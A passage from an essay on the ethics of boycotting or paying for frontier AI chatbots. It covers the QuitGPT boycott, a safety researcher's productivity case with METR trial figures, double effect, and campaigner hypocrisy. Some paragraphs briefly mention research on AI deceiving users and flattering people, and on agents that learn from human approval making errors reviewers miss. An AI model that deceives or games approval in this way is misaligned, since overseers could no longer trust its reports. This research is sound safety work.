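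A boycott can work through publicity with far fewer people than it would need to hurt sales. In "A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism" (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that a company was more likely to give way when the boycott got more media attention. That fits what happened at OpenAI better than an explanation based on sales.

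Attention does not always make a boycott succeed. *Dream machine* (2026), a paper on AI in the creative industries, describes protests in 2024 against two films, one with three brief AI-generated images and the other with AI-generated posters. Campaigners called for a total boycott of the first film, *Late Night with the Devil*, but audiences went anyway, and the paper concludes that outrage about AI rarely changes what people buy. Two films are weak evidence, and a successful film may still have lost some viewers. People who wanted to see *Late Night with the Devil* also had no substitute for it, whereas people who left ChatGPT could switch to a similar chatbot the same day.

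Bregman's historical examples support his point about narrowness better than his point about ease. Walking to work for a year, as Montgomery's bus boycotters did, was not easy, and their boycott ended only after the US Supreme Court upheld a ruling against segregated buses. The Nestlé boycott was easy to join but took seven years to win its main concession, an agreement to follow international rules on marketing baby formula. TechRadar also disputes that leaving ChatGPT is so easy for heavy users, though Anthropic had made it easier by letting new users import the memories another chatbot had stored about them.

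A specific demand matters because it gives the company a way to end the boycott. Managers can compare what they would lose by giving way with what they are losing to the boycott, and consider how likely giving way is to stop it. OpenAI probably gave up very little by rewording a clause about surveillance. If a boycott of the same size had demanded that OpenAI stop training more powerful models, its managers would almost certainly have refused, because they would have been giving up most of what their investors are paying for to protect a fraction of a percent of revenue.

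So people who oppose capability development would do better to demand something a company can accept, such as letting outsiders inspect each new model before its release. One of QuitGPT's demands is close to this. Bregman writes that OpenAI helped launch a $125 million political fund that attacks politicians who try to pass AI safety laws. The analyst has a reason to want that spending to stop, regardless of her view of Trump.

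In Nefsky's terms, joining a boycott can help when it might still fail for lack of people, though each person's part is small even if it succeeds. Those who join can also recruit others, and Bregman asks everyone who leaves to tell at least one person why. If each new member persuades half a person on average, one person's decision eventually leads to two cancellations, including their own (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and if each persuades nine tenths of a person, it leads to ten.

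Alberto looks for a tipping point in a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. Groups of 20 people settled on a shared convention in a coordination game, and then some members secretly working with the researchers pushed for a different one. They converted nobody when they made up less than 25% of a group, but at 25% the whole group changed. In one trial, a fifth such member made the difference. A quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users would be about 225 million people, roughly 50 times as many as QuitGPT claims.

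The experiment did not test consumer products, as the article warns. Its players had to agree with one another to succeed, but people can use different chatbots, so there is no reason to expect the market to tip at 25%. The finding may be more relevant to a small community that shares norms. In an office of 20 people who worry about AI, five who refuse to pay for it might change what the others consider normal.

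### The argument before QuitGPT

People on the AI safety forums had discussed a boycott about three years earlier, with a different aim. *Why not just boycott LLMs?*, a post written when chatbots were new, compared it to veganism. One vegan makes no visible difference to the meat market, but the number of vegans in Germany doubled between 2016 and 2020, and meat consumption was falling. The post suggested that people who couldn't abstain should use chatbots as little and as late as possible, and avoid promoting them. It also argued that the timing was good because few workplaces expected anyone to use a chatbot yet. A PhD applicant, for instance, was still competing with some applicants who hadn't used a chatbot to improve their proposals.

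The replies were mostly sceptical. One commenter predicted that boycotters would fall behind enthusiasts and become irrelevant, as had happened to people who left social media for good reasons. Another pointed out that being vegan rarely harms a career, while a chatbot gives some workers a large advantage they can use in secret, and guessed that at most 1–10% of people would stick to a boycott.

QuitGPT fell below the bottom of that range. Its 4.5 million supporters equal about 0.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 200,000 cancellations equal 0.4% of its subscribers. The boycott avoided the objection about careers, because someone who switches to another chatbot can work as well as before. But allowing that switch meant giving up the forum author's aim of reducing demand for all such products.

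### Where the customers went

QuitGPT's organisers say it is "not an anti-AI movement", and Bregman uses AI tools in his work every day. The campaign recommended smaller services such as Confer and Lumo, but also Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the last Friday of February and by 51% on the Saturday, doubling in two days. On 2 March, Claude's downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time, though Lee notes that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large.

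Someone who wants less capability development should consider the combined revenue of the frontier AI companies. Suppose 500,000 people cancel $20-a-month ChatGPT subscriptions and 400,000 of them switch to Claude at the same price. OpenAI loses $120 million a year, but Anthropic gains $96 million, so the companies together lose only $24 million.

The move to Claude may still do some good. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms at some risk to itself, and that weekend its app reached the top of Apple's US chart. If managers at other companies conclude that customers reward restraint, they may show more of it. Some people expect a company to build dangerously powerful AI whatever customers do, and would rather the most careful one built it first. A customer who pays the more careful company is also less complicit.

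However, Anthropic is also competing to develop more capable AI, so customers who reward its refusal also help fund its next model. The restraint they rewarded concerned surveillance and weapons, not the pace of development. Amodei objected to what he called "a narrow set of cases", and the contract he put at risk was for developing prototypes of frontier AI for national security. Alberto welcomes the boycott partly because it makes the industry more competitive, which protects consumers from a monopoly. Someone who thinks competition pushes companies to cut corners would see that effect as a drawback.

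Campaigners for a pause have treated OpenAI and Anthropic alike. Mediafax's *„Extincția este pe masă”* reports a march in San Francisco that began outside OpenAI and went on to Anthropic's offices, where protesters urged employees of both companies to quit. At a later protest, described in Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»*, former software engineer Zack M. Davis held a placard he had made with the help of AI. He argued that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Anthropic's supporters could use the same reasoning to explain why it has to keep up, but Davis concluded that only a treaty would work.

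If Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, that is a reason to choose Claude over ChatGPT, but it doesn't by itself show that paying for Claude is better than paying for neither. Suppose each dollar paid to OpenAI does harm that would cost 5 cents to offset, and each dollar paid to Anthropic does harm that would cost 3 cents to offset. Moving a dollar from OpenAI to Anthropic then prevents 2 cents of harm, but keeping the dollar prevents 5. Paying for Claude would be better than paying for neither only if each dollar Anthropic receives made the world safer. This might be true if Anthropic's success gives it enough influence over laws and its rivals, but one weekend of downloads is hardly evidence of that. It seems reasonable for the analyst to switch if she needs one of the two tools, but Anthropic's greater care is a weak reason to subscribe if she doesn't.

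She would also be subscribing alongside people who want the opposite of what she wants. According to Finance.ua's *Пользователи ChatGPT, Claude, Grok и Gemini подали иск против разработчиков*, subscribers to the main chatbots filed a class action over an alleged agreement between the developers to slow down. They accept that safety may require a pause, but claim that this agreement breaks competition law and makes their subscriptions less valuable. By Bazargan-Forward's test, customers with this kind of complaint come closer than the analyst to having made the company their agent, although the revenue figures do not distinguish her $20 from theirs.

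### A boycott of the technology itself

In September 2026 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised large language models for years, called for a boycott much closer to the analyst's concerns. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) argues that the leading companies admit they are doing something dangerous, have no serious plan for making it safe, and never asked the public for consent. He worries about engineered diseases, wars started or escalated by AI-generated disinformation, and attacks on critical infrastructure, but he doesn't expect AI to exterminate humanity. He would end the boycott once the technology could be trusted. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying it is time to make a deal with China, although a consumer boycott can't negotiate one.

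This boycott would be hard to win by Bregman's standards. It has many targets instead of one. The kinds of AI that Marcus trusts, such as search engines and route planners, can't draft the analyst's briefings. No company could end the boycott by meeting its demands, because, as Marcus says, the industry doesn't know how to make these models reliable. QuitGPT was easy to join because a rival sold nearly the same product, but an opponent of capability development objects to the rival too. Boycotts that come closer to stopping capability development require people to give up more.

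A conditional pledge might reduce the difficulty. People could promise to cancel their subscriptions with any company that refused a named safeguard, such as outside inspection, but only once a million others had made the same promise. They could then move to a company that had accepted the safeguard, or to an open-weight model a year behind. Nobody would have to give anything up until the group was large enough to attract attention, and each company could end the boycott against it by agreeing to the safeguard. A million subscriptions are worth only $240 million a year, so the pledge would depend on publicity as much as on money.

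A boycott can also grow by attracting people who have other complaints. KALW's discussion of the September rally included Michaël Trazzi, an organiser with Stop The AI Race, alongside climate, housing and tech-worker organisers. Such a coalition can recruit far more people than the forum authors could, but its members may be satisfied at different points. If OpenAI stopped working for ICE and the military, many of them would have reason to return as customers, and OpenAI could keep training its next model.

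## The safety researcher who works with frontier models

The analyst could write her briefings with last year's model, or with none, but a researcher who studies the newest models has less choice. Suppose he works at a small non-profit that tests whether AI systems deceive their users. He thinks frontier AI is dangerous and would like it to slow down, yet he spends $40,000 a year on Claude, about as much as 167 subscribers like the analyst. That is little by industry standards. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay.

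### What the bill buys

Part of his AI bill pays for access to the models he studies. If he wants to know whether Claude lies under pressure, he has to run Claude, just as a laboratory that tests cigarettes has to buy some. Other safety questions are about language models in general, and he may be able to study those on a small open-weight model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, looked for ways to train out faults such as deception and flattery. They did most of their work on open-weight models with two to seven billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and the fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

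Another part of the bill is for work he could do himself, but more slowly. Claude writes the code for his experiments, reads the logs and summarises papers.

He also believes that using the newest models makes him a better judge of AI. Someone who has never watched an AI agent (a model that carries out a long task by itself) go wrong may worry about the wrong things, or miss how fast the systems are improving. That justifies some use of frontier models, but a few hours a week would probably teach him most of what he needs to know. The main defence of a large bill is therefore likely to be that the models speed up his work, a claim that researchers have tested.

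### Felt speed and measured speed

The best-known test comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on the study's large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Most of the programmers used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

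The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and machine-learning experts who had read a description of the study were even further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output, and had knowledge of their own projects that the AI lacked. Some also found that the work took less effort with AI, which may be why it felt faster.

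A safety researcher's work differs in most of these respects. He writes short programs for new experiments, often on top of code he has never seen, and Becker and colleagues think AI could well speed up such work substantially. The models have also improved a great deal since early 2025. He can therefore infer little about his own work from the 19% slowdown. He should worry more about the 39-point gap between the programmers' perceived and recorded speed, because he has no obvious protection against the same mistake.

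METR began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers who had also taken part in the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both estimates are uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for that reason, and one avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger, but the data can't show by how much.

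People's own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, more than half of them researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR asked the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

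### When the model does the safety research

None of these studies measured safety research separately. Chen and colleagues came closer by building "automated alignment researchers", agents that run on Claude Opus 4.8. Five agents at a time worked on one fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again. For all ten faults studied, the best-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

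For comparison, 28 safety researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience, each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents found a better method than the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour.

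The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which scored well by luck. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic, which sells the model. Still, the results are direct evidence that a frontier model can cheaply fix known faults that a standard test already measures, which is one kind of useful safety work.

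Much safety research is harder to check than capability research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that a capability researcher can usually train a model and look at its score. A safety researcher can't safely release a powerful model to see whether it turns on its users. They have to rely on indirect signs, and human judgement about what those signs mean may be systematically wrong. AI agents that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice. A researcher who relied on these agents could publish twice as much and end up more confident in a false conclusion.

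If Bowkis and colleagues are right, AI may help capability research more than safety research. In 2026, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Safety researchers who gave up the same tools would fall further behind, which is a reason to keep using them. But the researcher can't assume that AI speeds up his work as much as it speeds up Anthropic's.

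### The productivity justification

His defence of the bill is an argument with four premises:

1. By paying for Claude, he contributes a little to a dangerous development.
2. With Claude, he does more work that makes the development less dangerous.
3. The extra work prevents more harm than his payment causes.
4. It is permissible to do something that prevents more harm than it causes, if nothing less harmful would do as much good.

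It follows that he may pay.

Thomas Kwa, whom Becker and colleagues thank for comments on their 2025 trial, gave a shorter version on LessWrong. He called using chatbots without guilt a "no-brainer", because they made him at least a few percent more productive, over a billion people used them anyway, and a boycott was nowhere near the best way to help the world. He was answering someone who had compared using a chatbot to eating at the best restaurant in town when its owner had killed your family and got away with it. Most people wouldn't eat there, even if their meal harmed nobody. Kwa thought the comparison failed because OpenAI had developed ChatGPT out of recklessness rather than malice. The reply was that most people would avoid the restaurant even if the owner had killed the family recklessly.

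The reply seems right about restaurants, and Kwa's gain in productivity does not remove that kind of aversion. Kwa cites the gain to show that using the tool does more good than harm. Another participant found this defence "laughable" considering where the technology might lead. That criticism is too hasty if the extra work goes into preventing that outcome, but fair otherwise.

### Is $40,000 too much?

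Suppose the researcher works 1,800 hours a year and an hour of his research is worth $150, the rate Chen and colleagues paid. Suppose also that offsetting the harm from each dollar he pays Anthropic takes 10 cents of safety funding, as in the 2026 estimate for a subscription. Offsetting the harm from his $40,000 then costs $4,000. The $40,000 itself also counts, because his funders could have spent it on other safety work. Using Claude therefore has to produce at least $44,000 worth of extra research, which is 293 hours, or about 16% more output.

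The trials measured time per task, which converts into output like this:

extra output = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time saved) − 1

He breaks even if AI cuts the time a task takes by 14%. The table shows the result for each published estimate, assuming that estimate applies to all his work.

| Effect of AI on his work | Source of the estimate | Extra hours of research | Value at $150 an hour | Value minus $44,000 |
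|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks take 19% longer | METR's 2025 trial | −287 | −$43,000 | −$87,000 |
| Tasks take 4% less time | 2026 follow-up, new recruits | 75 | $11,000 | −$33,000 |
| Tasks take 18% less time | 2026 follow-up, returning programmers | 395 | $59,000 | $15,000 |
| 1.4 times as much value | METR's survey, lowest median | 720 | $108,000 | $64,000 |
| 2 times as much value | METR's survey, highest median | 1,800 | $270,000 | $226,000 |

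The result depends mostly on the assumed speed-up. The balance differs by more than $300,000 between the top and bottom rows, with every other assumption held fixed. The harm per dollar matters less. At Dickens's high estimate of $1.09, the harm rises to $43,600, which makes the balance negative in the 18% row but not in the two rows below it.

The calculation doesn't require him to know how much a dollar of safety funding reduces the risk, because it measures both the harm and his time in dollars of safety funding. It does assume that an hour of his work is about as useful as the average hour that safety funding buys. If his results also help developers build stronger models, an hour of his work could be worth much less, or even do harm.

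The size of the bill matters too. If AI made him 3% more productive, which is roughly Kwa's claim, he would gain 54 hours worth $8,100. That is about thirty times the combined cost and harm of a $240 subscription, but less than a fifth of that total for his own bill. If he spent as much as OpenAI's median researcher, about $550,000 over a working year, he would have to get more than three times as much done to justify the spending. If half of his $40,000 pays for tests on Claude, productivity gains have to justify only the other half, and 8% more output would be enough.

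### An estimate he would like to be high

His case therefore depends on how much the tool helps him. Nobody has measured this, and he would like the answer to be high. He enjoys the tool, his colleagues use it, and without it he would have to write the tedious code himself. People seem to overrate AI's help even without such a motive. In METR's trial, the economists had no tool to defend, yet their estimates were further off than the programmers'. Having a motive also makes him less likely to look for the error.

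The highest estimates deserve the most suspicion. In METR's survey, seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports polls in which Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into their answers.

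He could run a small trial on himself, flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI for each task and recording the time. This would guard against wishful thinking, but chance could still distort the result. Even with 246 tasks, METR's 2025 estimate ranged from 2% to 39% slower. With 40 tasks and similar variation, the range would be about 45 percentage points either side of the estimate, so he could detect a halving of his time but not the 14% he needs. He may learn more by asking a colleague to compare what he produced in months of heavy and light use, without telling the colleague which were which.

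### Would a weaker model do?

The argument also requires that nothing less harmful would do as much good. For routine work, he can probably use a cheaper model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 for most tasks, smaller models for simple ones, and the more expensive Fable 5.2 for harder work. A cheaper Claude model or an open-weight one would reduce what he pays Anthropic.

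For programming, a weaker model might slow him down a lot. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. With Fable 5, people got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight. The study tested only one task, which was closer to capability work than to safety work. But if his own programming were similar, he would lose 3.6 hours in every eight by using the weaker model, worth $540. His whole bill is about $174 per working day and does about $17 worth of harm, so he would give up far more than he prevented.

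That reasoning depends on the stronger model's work being good enough to use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees. If the safety researcher has to check everything carefully anyway, the strongest model's advantage may shrink.

A weaker model can sometimes help improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 look for training data that would correct an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the corrected model scored 65% on their test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker on a general measure of capability, so the result doesn't show that a year-old model could do the same.

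### Would the same reasoning excuse anyone?

If everyone in AI safety reasoned like him, the damage would still be small. Dickens put the field's spending at no more than $100 million a year. If a third of that went to Anthropic, it would be about 0.05% of the company's annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

But some people who build frontier models make the same argument for a whole company, saying that they have to build the models in order to learn how to make them safe. The researcher can't object to the form of this argument, since it is his own, but he can dispute the amounts of harm and benefit involved. His payment does perhaps $4,000 worth of harm, and other people can examine the work he produces in return. A frontier AI company contributes far more to the danger, and its claim to reduce the danger overall is much harder to check. A user whose extra hours go into advertising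 can't use the argument unless she gives some of the proceeds to safety work.

### Double effect

So far, the defence has been a matter of weighing good against harm. The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, adds conditions about what the person intends. On the usual statement, someone may do an act that has a good effect and a bad one if four conditions hold:

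- The act is acceptable in itself.
- The person intends only the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
- The good is important enough to justify the bad.

A doctor may give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve his pain, foreseeing that it might shorten his life, but may not kill him to relieve the pain.

The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2026) has applied the doctrine to chatbots, though the bad effect he discusses is much milder. He sometimes feels grateful when an AI gives him a good answer, and he considers the feeling inappropriate. He thinks he may still use the chatbot if he doesn't intend the feeling and the benefits are large enough.

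The doctrine of double effect adds a condition to the Catholic rules about material cooperation, that the harm must not be a means to the good. The researcher who pays to test Claude for deception would get the same results if Anthropic never spent his money, so his contribution to its next model is a side effect.

The answer is different for a researcher who pays Anthropic partly because he wants it to build a model strong enough to take over alignment research. He relies on capability development as a means to safety. If that development is wrong, double effect doesn't allow him to promote it, even if his arithmetic looks better than the first researcher's. He could reply that developing more capable AI is justified when the purpose is to make AI safe, but then he no longer opposes all of the development he is paying for. Or he could say that he only intends to use whatever models the companies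 build anyway, but then he shouldn't be disappointed if Anthropic cancels the next one.

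## The campaigner who uses a chatbot

A campaigner depends on people's trust much more than a safety researcher does, because other scientists can check his results whatever tools he pays for. Suppose she organises marches for a pause in frontier AI development, talks to journalists, and pays $20 a month for Claude to draft her press releases and sort her email. Like the researcher, she can argue that the tool lets her do more of the work that reduces the danger. But some of that gain disappears if people who learn about her subscription stop listening to her.

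### What campaigners say about their own use

Will Petillo, who helps new volunteers get started at PauseAI, told the podcaster Jacob Haimes in May 2025 that using a technology is "entirely consistent" with thinking the world would be better off without it. He was speaking for himself, not for the organisation. He separates what people do as citizens from what they do as consumers. He thinks one person giving up ChatGPT doesn't noticeably slow AI down, and that shaming others into giving it up could start a culture war. As an activist, he cares about what the companies do and what the law requires of them.

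PauseAI's demand is compatible with this view. The group's *FAQ* asks for a ban on more powerful general systems until developers can prove them safe and they are under democratic control. Almost all existing AI would stay legal, and the group doesn't regard current models as an existential threat to humanity. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause on training models larger than GPT-4. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the letter did not call for a halt to the use of systems already on the market. ControlAI's *Andrea Miotti*, a page about the group's founder, describes a campaign to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. Such a ban would presumably not affect today's chatbots either.

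Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. His best guess is that AI will kill him. In Raskin's *Interview with Nate Soares*, he says he uses a language model about once a week, or daily if he counts the Gemini answers in Google searches. Mostly he asks it to find papers he half remembers, "like a better Google". He might let one do the tedious parts of his hobby programming. He doesn't have ChatGPT on his phone because he hasn't found it very useful, and he didn't want a model to write his book because the result would have been gibberish. His reasons for limiting his use are practical, and he would presumably use the tools more if they were better at what he does.

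### Calling for a rule without following it alone

Someone who calls the campaigner a hypocrite may mean that she breaks her own rule, that she pretends to be better than she is, or that she has no right to blame others. One of these charges could be true and another false.

Her rule is about training more powerful models, so she doesn't break it by using an existing one. But she pays a company that spends part of her money on training, so in effect she is helping to fund something she thinks the law should forbid. She needs a further defence for that, and the usual one is that she wants a rule that binds everyone and never promised to follow it alone.

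Fishing shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose a fleet has 100 boats, and each boat that fishes out of season earns $10,000 but depletes the stock, which costs every boat $200 in later catches. If all of them stop, each owner gives up $10,000 and saves $20,000. An owner who stops alone gives up the same $10,000 but saves only $200. He can campaign for a closed season and keep fishing until it becomes law, because he wants everybody to stop.

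If he stopped alone, though, his restraint would do some good, because the other 99 owners would gain $19,800 between them, nearly twice what he lost. His defence is therefore that stopping alone would be unfair, since he would bear the whole cost for people who won't do the same for him. If the other boats would catch whatever fish he left, stopping alone would achieve nothing, and he could defend himself without appealing to fairness.

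The campaigner is somewhere between these two cases. Investors would replace some of the money she withheld from Anthropic, but probably not all of it, so cancelling would do a little good. If she would lose several hours a week without the tool, she can fairly say that this is a lot to ask of one person for so small an effect. She has little basis for that objection if she would lose only ten minutes.

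The defence fails completely when acting alone achieves most of what the rule is for. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery and favoured ending it gradually by law, yet he enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. He could have argued that freeing them would not end slavery in Virginia, but they would have been free whatever other slaveholders did.

It also fails if she wouldn't accept a pause herself. Under a pause, her chatbot would stop getting much better and might become more expensive. If she would look for a way around the pause, she is asking for a rule that binds only other people.

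Her position is also harder to defend when she asks individuals to act before there is a rule. Protesters in San Francisco have urged AI company employees to quit. An engineer could reply, in almost her own words, that one resignation changes nothing and only a treaty will help. She could answer that an engineer contributes far more than a subscriber, and she would probably be right. But her defence would then rest on how little she contributes, and she would have given up the claim that nobody needs to act alone.

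The companies can also use the defence. Petillo says that nobody is seriously asking one company or one country to slow down regardless of what the others do. The demands at a march in London in February 2026 fit that position. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta to demand that the chief executives publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. The campaigner already supports a pause publicly, so she is asking the executives to do what she does. If she demanded that Anthropic stop training tomorrow whatever its rivals did, she would have to explain why "not alone" excuses her and not Anthropic. She might say that a leading company could change what the others do by stopping, and that she can't.

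### Pretending to be better than one is

People seem to dislike hypocrites mainly for misleading them. In "Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?" (2017), the psychologist Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people who heard someone condemn a behaviour took this as evidence that the speaker didn't engage in it. Condemnation convinced them even more than a plain statement that the speaker behaved well. Participants judged hypocrites more harshly than people who directly lied about their own conduct. But they did not think badly of "honest" hypocrites, who condemned something and admitted to doing it too. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not make participants judge hypocrites less harshly.

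When the campaigner tells a crowd that the AI companies are gambling with everyone's lives, many people will assume she doesn't buy their products, so she will have misled those people without saying anything false. If Jordan and colleagues are right, she can avoid most of the resentment by mentioning her subscription before someone else does.

The French writer Benoît Labourdette reaches a similar conclusion in *Conscious compromise with artificial intelligence* (2026). He argues that in most intellectual settings, criticising AI now "requires using it at least occasionally", because people write with tools that have AI built in, and critics who have never explored what it can do tend to repeat one another's warnings. He describes a rigorous article on ChatGPT's ideological biases whose draft Claude had reviewed, and a union's attack on language models that read as if a language model had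 written it. He doesn't think these critics are hypocrites in the moral sense, because they haven't noticed what they are doing. But attentive readers notice, and lobbyists on the other side can use it against them. He recommends saying in the text that AI helped to write it, and why, for example because parliament had set a tight deadline.

"Requires" is too strong, since Soares and his co-author wrote a book against building superintelligence without having a model write it, and anyone can still write a leaflet without one. Labourdette is more convincing about knowledge, but a campaigner, like the safety researcher, can learn most of what she needs from a few hours' use.

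*Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the EA Forum, includes this kind of disclosure. It shares Bregman's argument for the boycott, then adds that the writer's own organisation, OneDay Health, had received free credits for OpenAI's models and still used one in a tool for clinical decisions. Readers could then decide how much that mattered.

Others would advise the campaigner to keep quiet. In the comments on *10 non-boring ways I've used AI in the last month*, a LessWrong post, one participant suggests that the real danger may be making AI seem normal, and that someone could use it a lot without mentioning it outside AI safety circles. This may be good advice for a private person because it reduces free publicity for AI, but a public campaigner who follows it creates the false impression that people resent. She can probably avoid both the publicity and the false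 impression by never recommending the product, adding a disclosure to anything it drafts, and telling the truth when a journalist asks.

She should write her letters to politicians herself. Petillo told Haimes that PauseAI's lobbyist in Washington had asked policymakers what would make them take the lead on AI. One answer was ten letters from constituents within a week. Letters have this effect because few people write them and each one shows that somebody cared enough to make the effort. Petillo thinks a personal paragraph counts for more than a form letter for the same reason. A letter written by a chatbot loses most of this value if the official can tell, and misleads him about the sender's effort if he can't.

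### "Who are you to talk?"

A drunk driver who scolds another drunk driver may be entirely right, but the other driver can still ask what business he has saying it. Philosophers say that the first driver lacks the standing to blame. R. Jay Wallace, a moral philosopher at Berkeley, argued in a 2010 article that such hypocrisy fails to treat people as equals, because the hypocrite exposes others to criticism from which he protects himself.

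The campaigner's criticism can be true even if she has lost the standing to make it. Whether a government should pause AI development depends on the risks and on whether a pause would work. Her subscription to Claude is not evidence about either, so a minister who rejects her proposal because of it is making a mistake in reasoning. An Anthropic employee can still fairly ask why she blames him, even if she has an answer.

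Some campaigners do blame individuals. Foom's *The moral critic of the AI industry*, an interview with PauseAI US founder Holly Elmore, describes her response to a man who had posted a long, anguished explanation of his decision to work at Anthropic. He thought technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore called the post "grade A cope". If someone who paid Anthropic $240 a year said the same, he could reply that that person was helping to pay his salary.

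She would still keep some standing, because standing comes in degrees. A driver doing 32 in a 30 zone can criticise one doing 90. On accounts of complicity that count knowing contribution, her contribution is slight and an engineer's may be large, so she can criticise him for the difference. She has much less standing to criticise another subscriber. It would be hard to accuse her of exempting herself if she said that everyone who pays these companies, herself included, bears some responsibility, and that she is trying to get governments to settle the matter.

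### What audiences made of climate advocates

In February 2007, the day after Al Gore's film about climate change won an Oscar, a think tank in Tennessee said that his house used more than 20 times as much electricity as the average American home. This may have changed what people thought of the film, though it gave them no information about the climate.

Attari, Krantz and Weber tested whether such facts matter in *Statements about climate researchers’ carbon footprints affect their credibility* (2016). They wrote 18 short descriptions of climate researchers who differed in how much energy they used, and showed them to Americans in two large online surveys, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). Participants rated how credible the researcher was and said whether they intended to fly less, save energy at home and take public transport.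 They found researchers with smaller footprints more credible and were more willing to follow their advice. The 2016 paper also reports that participants' politics affected their attitudes to the researchers, but that the researcher's gender made little difference.

*No One's Perfect*, the researchers' look back at this work in Behavioral Scientist, calls the differences in credibility huge. It also reports the surprising finding that participants cared more about a researcher's energy use at home than about flying, although flying added far more to the researcher's footprint. So participants weren't judging researchers by how much harm they did.

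Unlike those researchers, who advised people to use less energy while using a lot themselves, the campaigner is asking for a law. Calling for a rule that binds everyone may answer the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't stop an audience from reacting to her own conduct. *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints* (2019), by the same three researchers, found that people were also less likely to support policies to cut emissions when the researcher advocating them had a large footprint. In a second experiment, a large footprint did much less damage to a researcher's credibility if the researcher had since reduced it.

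Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on critics of AI. Researchers could easily do so by showing people the same speech calling for a pause in AI development and varying one line about whether the speaker uses ChatGPT. There are reasons to expect a smaller effect than in the climate studies. About half of American adults use chatbots themselves, and people have no settled idea of what counts as heavy use. The climate studies also told participants about the footprint, while most people at a march will never learn which software the organiser pays for. Those studies measured what people said they would do, and such intentions may not last or lead to action.

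The finding about home energy suggests that the size of her contribution may hardly matter to an audience. An obviously AI-generated picture on a leaflet could do her more damage than a pension fund heavily invested in chip makers. The picture is more likely to do that damage in a broad campaign. A director of PauseAI's Australian branch estimates that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. Some of them will object to the picture itself.

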